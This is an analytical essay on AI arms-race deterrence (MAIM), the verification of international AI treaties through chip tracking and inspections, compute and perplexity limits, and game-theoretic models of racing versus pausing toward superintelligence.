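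David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) objects in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that an intelligence recursion is about the latest point at which a red line could be drawn, and that it might move too quickly for a rival to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have a recursion taking months or years to reach superintelligence, and that inspections could support earlier limits if those projections proved wrong.

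Abecassis finds a circularity in the case for those inspections. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threat of sabotage gives a state leverage to demand them. But the threat is only believable if the state can tell when its rival has crossed the line, and it may need the inspections to do that. Hendrycks and Khoja expect spying to provide this information at first, because intelligence agencies already watch foreign AI projects and the laboratories are easy to penetrate. That may be enough initially, but spying would become less effective if companies tightened their security, which they have other good reasons to do.

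In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that spies could not reliably judge a rival's progress from its chips, data centres and computing power, since better algorithms can matter as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised officials in Washington in January 2025 with its R1 model, which it built with much less infrastructure than its American rivals had used. AI development is also spread over many laboratories, and spying on a rival's progress is hard to distinguish from stealing its secrets to overtake it.

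Arnold describes two mistakes the United States could make in judging China's AI progress. It might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, take this for a race to superintelligence and attack for no reason. Or it might miss a new design and respond too late. The second mistake could be fatal, so a frightened government would lean towards the first. If each side knew the other reasoned this way, both would have a motive to strike early.

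Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility is dangerous but say it would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposal. Agreed steps and better information should reduce the risk. They are right that states might attack each other's projects even if nobody had written about MAIM. Still, a government that has announced a policy of sabotage is under pressure to act on doubtful intelligence, because its threats lose credibility if it waits. In their own critique, Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

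### Whether the threat would deter anyone

Suppose that a state can see its rival's project clearly. It still has to threaten something bad enough to change the rival's mind. Abecassis distinguishes deterrence by denial, which convinces an opponent that an action will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which makes the opponent worse off even if the action succeeds. MAIM relies mainly on denial, and he doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a project. Developers can restore an earlier copy of a damaged model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games he had seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI work, which slowed both sides but never stopped either. (He admits that this is a small sample.)

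The delay caused by sabotage is a small loss compared with a chance at world dominance. To threaten a greater loss, a state would have to threaten targets outside AI, which would increase the danger of a general war. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr made the related point that a state loses its AI programme whether it halts or suffers a successful attack, so the threat leaves it no worse off for continuing. Unless the sabotage is certain to work, continuing offers some chance of success.

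Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful even against a rival that will not stop. Such a rival would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would leave less for research. It might choose safer methods if the threats applied specifically to a recursion. If it hid its work and refused to talk, other states would have good evidence of its intentions and could justify sterner measures. They think that in practice no state would make an all-out bid for superintelligence if it expected this response.

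The RAND argument probably overstates how similar halting is to losing. A state that voluntarily stops a recursion keeps its chips and staff and can still use existing models, whereas a state that is attacked may lose a data centre worth billions of dollars and come close to war. But the reply also claims less than the March paper did. Slowing a determined rival and exposing its intentions would be worthwhile, but the March paper claimed that such a rival would expect its project to fail.

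It is unclear whether anyone would carry out the threat. Mazarr thinks that neither power could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja describe fewer, more fragile targets: data centres too large and hot to bury easily, and a chip supply chain that a powerful state could block for months or years. Rehman and his colleagues call the threats "unilateral and coercive", but Hendrycks and Khoja regard the pursuit of total dominance as the aggressive act and sabotage as self-defence. That view could become common, but at present most governments would regard a training run as ordinary business and a missile attack on a data centre as an act of war.

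### Delaney's estimate

Eight months after his article with Wildeford, Delaney estimated probabilities for the steps of the argument in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (December 2025). He assumes for simplicity that the United States leads and China attempts the sabotage. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that its attacks will delay American AI by at least six months. If they do, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a third world war.

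The chance of all three is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252, or about 25 percent.

These figures are one analyst's degrees of belief, supported by reasons but not by data or a formal model. Delaney's first figure is not higher because the Chinese establishment may find talk of world dominance too speculative, and many influential people in China doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. For the second, he weighs China's strong motive against its fear of retaliation. For example, an American commander might not be able to tell a conventional long-range missile from a nuclear one. China might also prefer to steal American models and keep up. For the third, he expects Americans to want to avoid a major war, but hawks could present any concession as surrender.

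Because the three figures are multiplied, a fall in any one lowers the result proportionally. If China were half as likely to carry out effective sabotage, the 25 percent would drop to about 13. Certainty about the first step would raise the result only to 36 percent, and certainty about either of the others would raise it to 42. A 50 percent chance would require all three to be about 79 percent. The *Qiushi* essay's warning about an intelligence explosion is a reason to raise the first figure a little, but going from 70 to 80 percent would add fewer than four points to the result.

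The figures also depend on one another. Delaney notes that China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to escalate. If the chance of American retreat fell from 60 to 40 percent and the other figures stayed fixed, the total would be about 17 percent. If China's willingness to attack then fell to 45 percent, the total would be about 13 percent.

His second step already includes a delay of six months, so his own figures imply a 42 percent chance of such a delay (0.7 × 0.6), whether or not the United States then gives way. Because that step requires actual attacks, the calculation omits the case in which deterrence works best, where Washington sees the danger and never starts to race. It also omits Russia, which Delaney thinks may have more reason than China to use sabotage because it cannot compete in AI. The 25 percent figure may therefore be too low as an estimate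 of the chance that threats will slow AI down, and it does not measure how long a slowdown would last.

### Deterrence as a substitute for a treaty

In March 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues presented MAIM as a way to get stability without lengthy treaty negotiations. States only had to recognise the situation they were in. By September, the emphasis had shifted. Hendrycks and Khoja wrote that minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaties but that more stable forms include verification and enforcement, and they called MAIM's tools "the scaffolding for legitimately enforceable agreements". On this account, rivals would accept inspections because the alternative was sabotage.

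The change is sensible, since several of the stabilising measures are hard to imagine without an agreement. A promise to leave data centres exposed is worth little unless both sides make it and can check it. The precedent for such a promise, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, took about two and a half years to negotiate. Delaney likewise thinks a MAIM regime's survival would depend on verification, because a state unable to tell whether its rival was complying would be tempted to break out first.

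Without an agreement, deterrence may also be short-lived. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that MAIM would slow both sides, whereas a race would speed them up, but warns that AI-driven surveillance and better defences could make covert sabotage impossible. Only the threat of missiles would then remain, and a standoff based on that alone would be dangerously unstable.

Mazarr instead wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to disperse and harden their own. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment at which one country could seize control. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also recommend resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, and say outright that their plan does not restrict the pace of progress. This approach might prevent a war, but it offers little to people who want a treaty because they fear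 losing control of AI. A dispersed, hidden industry would also be much harder to inspect if governments later decided they wanted a treaty.

Abecassis would keep the threats but move the red lines back to the production of advanced chips and their concentration in data centres, which outsiders can see more easily. Deterrence would then prevent advanced AI from being developed at all, which would mean losing some of its benefits. With those red lines, MAIM would look much like the institute's draft treaty, which also allows force as a last resort. Barnett and Scher treat a regime of threatened sabotage as a possible stage on the way to a verified halt. They rate its risk of war as high and its risk of loss of control as medium, and both risks as low under the halt. They work for the same institute and favour the halt, and the ratings are their own judgements.

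The two approaches still differ in what happens before and after an attack. Under the draft, complaints and sanctions come before force, and members promise not to retaliate. MAIM in its minimal form has no such promise, so a government that ordered sabotage would have to guess how a nuclear-armed rival would respond. The promise might not hold if the target were the United States or China. It would be more useful against a smaller state that had refused to join, because both great powers could support the same action.

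## Whether cheating could be detected in time, and whether it would pay

A treaty and a threat of sabotage both fail if a state cannot tell what its rival is doing, and Koonin thinks that with AI it cannot. Enrichment plants and reactors are large, use materials that inspectors can count, and give off signals that satellites and seismometers pick up. Even a secret biological weapons programme might be exposed by orders for unusual DNA or by vaccination of the country's own population. He argues that training an AI model has no "unique observable footprint". Training a 70-billion-parameter model on a rented cluster looks from outside like running a weather forecast, and anyone with a credit card can rent the chips.

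Satellite images cannot show what a data centre is computing, but a treaty can let inspectors inside. Large training runs also need a lot of hardware. A run of 10^26 operations in 100 days needs about 11,600 H100s, with power, cooling and networking to match. The draft agreement's ceiling of 10^24 operations is harder to police, because about 390 H100s could reach it in a month. Someone at home could run or adjust an existing model, but could not train a new one at the frontier.

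### What inspectors could check

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart surveyed methods the United States and China might use to check each other's compliance, assuming that a well-resourced government was trying to cheat. They propose tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, because few firms make the chips and a government could spread one training run over many sites.

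| Method | What it could establish | Readiness, according to Scher and Thiergart |
|---|---|---|
| Site visits, chip counts and cameras | Declared chips stay where they are | Available now |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Whether a secret project exists | Strong precedents |
| Limits on data flow between groups of chips | The chips cannot usefully join a large training run | Small changes to existing equipment |
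| Tamper-proof processor attached to each chip | What the chip is doing | Under two years to design and test one version |
| Chips that report their own location | Where chips are, without a visit | Needs better protection against tampering |
| Rerunning declared work | The operator's records are honest | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| Judging a chip's activity from its power use | Whether it is training a model | Probably difficult against a state |
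| AI inspectors | Complex facts, without exposing secrets | Depends on advances in AI |

Limiting data flow works because training moves far more data than inference does. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange updates to its weights, while a chip that answers a user sends out only text. Inspectors could let 128 chips communicate freely as a group but restrict data flow in and out of the group. The group could still serve customers, and the inspectors would not need to see any code.

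Scher and Thiergart conclude that, given enough political will, governments could probably verify many kinds of agreement even if they had to do so very soon. Both worked for the institute behind the draft agreement, but their survey is fairly sober. Most of the methods still needed years of development, so a treaty signed soon would depend mainly on people visiting data centres and counting chips.

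Finding chips that a state never declared would take spies, informants or surprise inspections. The draft models such inspections on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but no state has ever demanded one under that convention, as Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*.

In that paper, Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance with the draft's limits on research, including automated review of a laboratory's code and sting operations. He also cites a study of the algorithmic innovations in two large models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with fewer than eight H100s. Nobody could reliably find every cluster of that size, and the draft lets people keep twice that many chips without declaring them.

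Inspectors would have some advantages. Many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, so a cheat would eventually need a bigger cluster to test them. Most researchers and investors would also leave the field once it became illegal. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, even with 10 percent of the effort a hundredfold gain in efficiency would take about 42 years instead of a little over four. The real slowdown would probably be smaller, because AI systems are taking over research work and a secret project could copy them at will.

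### Inspection and espionage

A verification method that reassures one side usually also gives it information about the other. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes the early 1963 negotiations over a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the parties needed inspections on the ground. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington asked for seven. Both numbers came from political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, not from technical calculations, and inspections also gave the visitors a chance to spy. The treaty the two sides signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive checks.

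Daley expects better technology to make this conflict worse for AI. Software that can find a forbidden training run in records of chip use can also reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments and how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power. The inspected government has to allow for what future software might reveal from the same records, so it hands over less, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the treaty in the other country then cite that doubt to demand stricter inspections, which would expose still more.

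His main remedy is "filterability", a system that passes on only the information needed to judge compliance and lets the inspected side check what left the building. He says it is still conjecture whether this could work against a hostile state. He also wants joint tests of the equipment before negotiating positions harden. Scientists ran such tests for the later nuclear test ban, but it took them two decades.

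The conflict is greatest under the arrangement Daley has in mind, in which both countries continue to develop AI and notify each other of large training runs. A moratorium would expose less, because a chip that is switched off reveals nothing and a limit on data flow reveals little about the work being done. Chips that do permitted work for an army or an intelligence service would be a problem under either arrangement.

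### Efficiency and the choice of limit

Daley points out that catching a forbidden run is of little use if someone has already finished and copied the model. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would pass 10^24 operations in 12 days, possibly before the two sides had resolved a complaint. But models trained with that much compute already exist, and the same cluster would need more than three years to reach 10^26. This gap between the ceiling and the frontier gives inspectors time, though only while a dangerous model takes a great many operations to train.

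Anthropic's figures suggest the gap is narrower than outsiders had thought. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, often far fewer. Sam McCandlish, its chief architect, disclosed this in December, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) ("Anthropic makes rare disclosure of loss curves and reveals three powerful internal models"). Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. A fixed cap on compute therefore allows more capable models every year unless the draft's limits on research hold. Negotiators could keep lowering the cap, but inspectors would then have to find ever smaller clusters.

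A limit on ability would avoid this. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text. A lower figure means a better model, whether the improvement came from more chips or from better algorithms. Developers would agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and would cross each one only after reaching a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting further transformative abilities once the logarithm of perplexity falls to about 0.68 to 0.7. He does not know what those abilities will be.

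Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's figures, but he thinks perplexity alone would make a poor limit. It describes a model after pre-training and leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for solving problems or completing tasks, so it misses much of what makes a model capable. It is also easy to game, and a limit based on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Davidmanheim adds that Anthropic's models break text into smaller pieces than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per piece and makes a simple comparison misleading.

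*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes someone from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who thought perplexity was a much better measure than compute alone. That may well be true for companies that want to keep a promise, but perplexity is less useful for catching a state that doesn't, because only someone with access to the model can measure it. Inspectors would still have to look for chips, since a large cluster takes up space and draws power.

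### The incentive to race

How much cheating inspectors would face depends on what a state could gain by it. Game theorists distinguish two situations that look alike from outside. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both held back, so a promise to stop would do little without enforcement. In a trust game, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does, and races only because it fears the other will. Good inspections might then be enough, because they remove that fear.

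*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents the first formal model of a race to superintelligence, in which competitors skimp on safety to win. In the model, the danger can grow when competitors know too much about one another's progress, which is an awkward result for advocates of inspections.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) extends this work by allowing leaders to regard a catastrophe as much worse than defeat. (Two of the seven authors, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban.) In the paper's model, two states each choose to race or to pause. The risk of catastrophe is 15 percent if a racing state wins and zero if a pausing state wins. A safe win is worth 1. The loser of a safe race gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so at W =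 1 the winner takes all. Each side loses C in a catastrophe.

The outcome also depends on the gap in capability and on technological uncertainty, σ, which determines how far luck can overcome a lead. Skipping safety work counts as an extra lead of 0.15. With equal rivals, W = 1 and σ = 0.2, a state that races against a pausing one wins 68 percent of the time. The formulas then give each state these expected payoffs:

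| This state | Its rival | C = 0.5 | C = 1 | C = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Races | Pauses | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Pauses | Races | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Races | Races | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.05 |

At C = 0.5 racing is always better, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. At C = 1 the best choice is to copy the rival, so the game is one of trust. At C = 2.5 pausing is always better. To find where one situation gives way to the next, let L be a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice. Racing pays against a pausing rival only while C is below

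W/0.15 × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × L − 1

and against a racing rival only while C is below

0.85W/0.15 × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × L − 1

When the rivals are equal, L is 0.5 and the two thresholds are 0.76 and 2.16. Both states race below 0.76 and both pause above 2.16. Between those values, the outcome depends on trust. If the loser keeps something, so that W is 0.7, the thresholds fall to 0.23 and 1.22.

If one state has a lead of 0.2 and W is still 1, its L falls to 0.27 and its rival's rises to 0.73. At C = 1 the leader pauses whatever its rival does, because it is likely to win anyway and does not want to risk a disaster. The laggard races, and would do so until C reached 1.57. This result is close to what Dodge and Hochberg predict for a treaty with China, although in this model the leader pauses out of self-interest.

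C is zero if a catastrophe would be no worse than total defeat, and 1 if the gap between catastrophe and defeat is as large as the gap between defeat and victory. Most people would presumably put human extinction well above 2.16. A leader who thought living under a rival was as bad as the end of the world would put it near zero and race. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear such a catastrophe, citing open letters, polls and the new state institutes for AI safety. The trend is less steady than they suggest. One of their examples is President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025.

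### When a larger disaster deters nobody

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion about fear. Tan models two states about to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work. V is the value of AGI, I the cost of the investment, π the probability that AGI is safe, D the harm a disaster does to each side, and S the share of the value that goes to the follower.

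Leader's payoff: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower's payoff: SπV − (1 − π)D

The disaster appears in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them. Going first is the better choice once V exceeds I / ((1 − 2S)π). Suppose that I is 10, the risk is 15 percent as before, and the winner takes all. A state will then deploy once V passes about 12, but it can expect an overall gain only if V exceeds 29 when D is 100, or 188 when D is 1,000. Tan calls the range between 12 and the higher threshold the "suicide region". A government in this region deploys even though it expects a loss, because it expects a larger one if its rival goes first. A bigger disaster widens the region without deterring either side. If each side also thinks it is more careful than its rival, a bigger disaster gives it a further reason to hurry.

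The two models give different results because they rest on different assumptions about waiting. Tan assumes the race is already under way and the rival will deploy regardless, so a state that waits faces the same danger and gives up the prize. In Roussel and colleagues' model, both states choose at the start, and a state that pauses still beats a racing rival 32 percent of the time. Because the pausing state's system would be safe, pausing lowers the risk for everyone.

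That describes careful development better than it describes a moratorium, under which a state actually stops. If a halted state could never win, then with equal rivals and W = 1, halting while the rival races would be worth −0.15C, and racing would be worth 0.425 − 0.15C. The catastrophe term cancels, as it does for Tan, so halting alone is worse than racing however large C is. If the rival has also halted, and a mutual halt is still worth 0.5 to each side, racing is worth 0.85 − 0.15C, which is less than halting once C passes 2.33. A government that feared catastrophe enough would therefore keep a treaty only as long as it believed its rival was keeping it too.

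Inspections matter even more for a government that is not frightened. At C = 0, secret racing would be worth 0.85, compared with 0.5 for compliance. If inspectors stopped half of all attempts in time and made the cheating government rejoin the halt, the penalty would have to be 0.35, about a third of the value of winning, to make cheating unprofitable. If they stopped nine in ten, a penalty of 0.04 would be enough. These calculations are illustrative, since neither model includes a chance of getting caught.

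### Changing the payoffs

Tan doubts that a voluntary pause or even a serious accident would stop the race, since neither changes the rewards. The first proposed remedy is liability. A developer would deposit money before deploying a system and forfeit it if it deployed without independent safety certification. For the decision to serve both sides' interests, the deposit would have to be twice what the disaster would cost each side. Tan accepts that nobody could pay that much for global ruin, though a smaller sum could discourage recklessness. The idea suits companies better than great powers, which would first have to agree on someone to hold their money.

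The second remedy is to share the prize. If the follower could count on half of the value, going first would bring no advantage. In the example above, with D at 1,000, a share of 48 percent would be enough to prevent premature deployment. But a state with a decisive strategic advantage could refuse to share. Tan still thinks inspections need to come with an arrangement of this kind. Inspections would ease tensions early on, when each side could see that the other was far from success, but a state that learned its rival was close might rush to deploy an unsafe system of its own.

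Both models imply that states have less reason to race if winning brings a smaller advantage. With equal rivals and σ = 0.2, a mutual pause is stable in the formulas of Roussel and colleagues at any value of C once W falls below 0.57. *Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung, one of those colleagues, and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, had already questioned whether the winner would gain a decisive advantage at all. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports two reasons for doubt: the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against a superintelligence, and other analysts expect spies to make any lead short-lived.

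Governments, however, act on the advantage they expect. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's view that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They also note that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so rivals may disagree about who is ahead and by how much.
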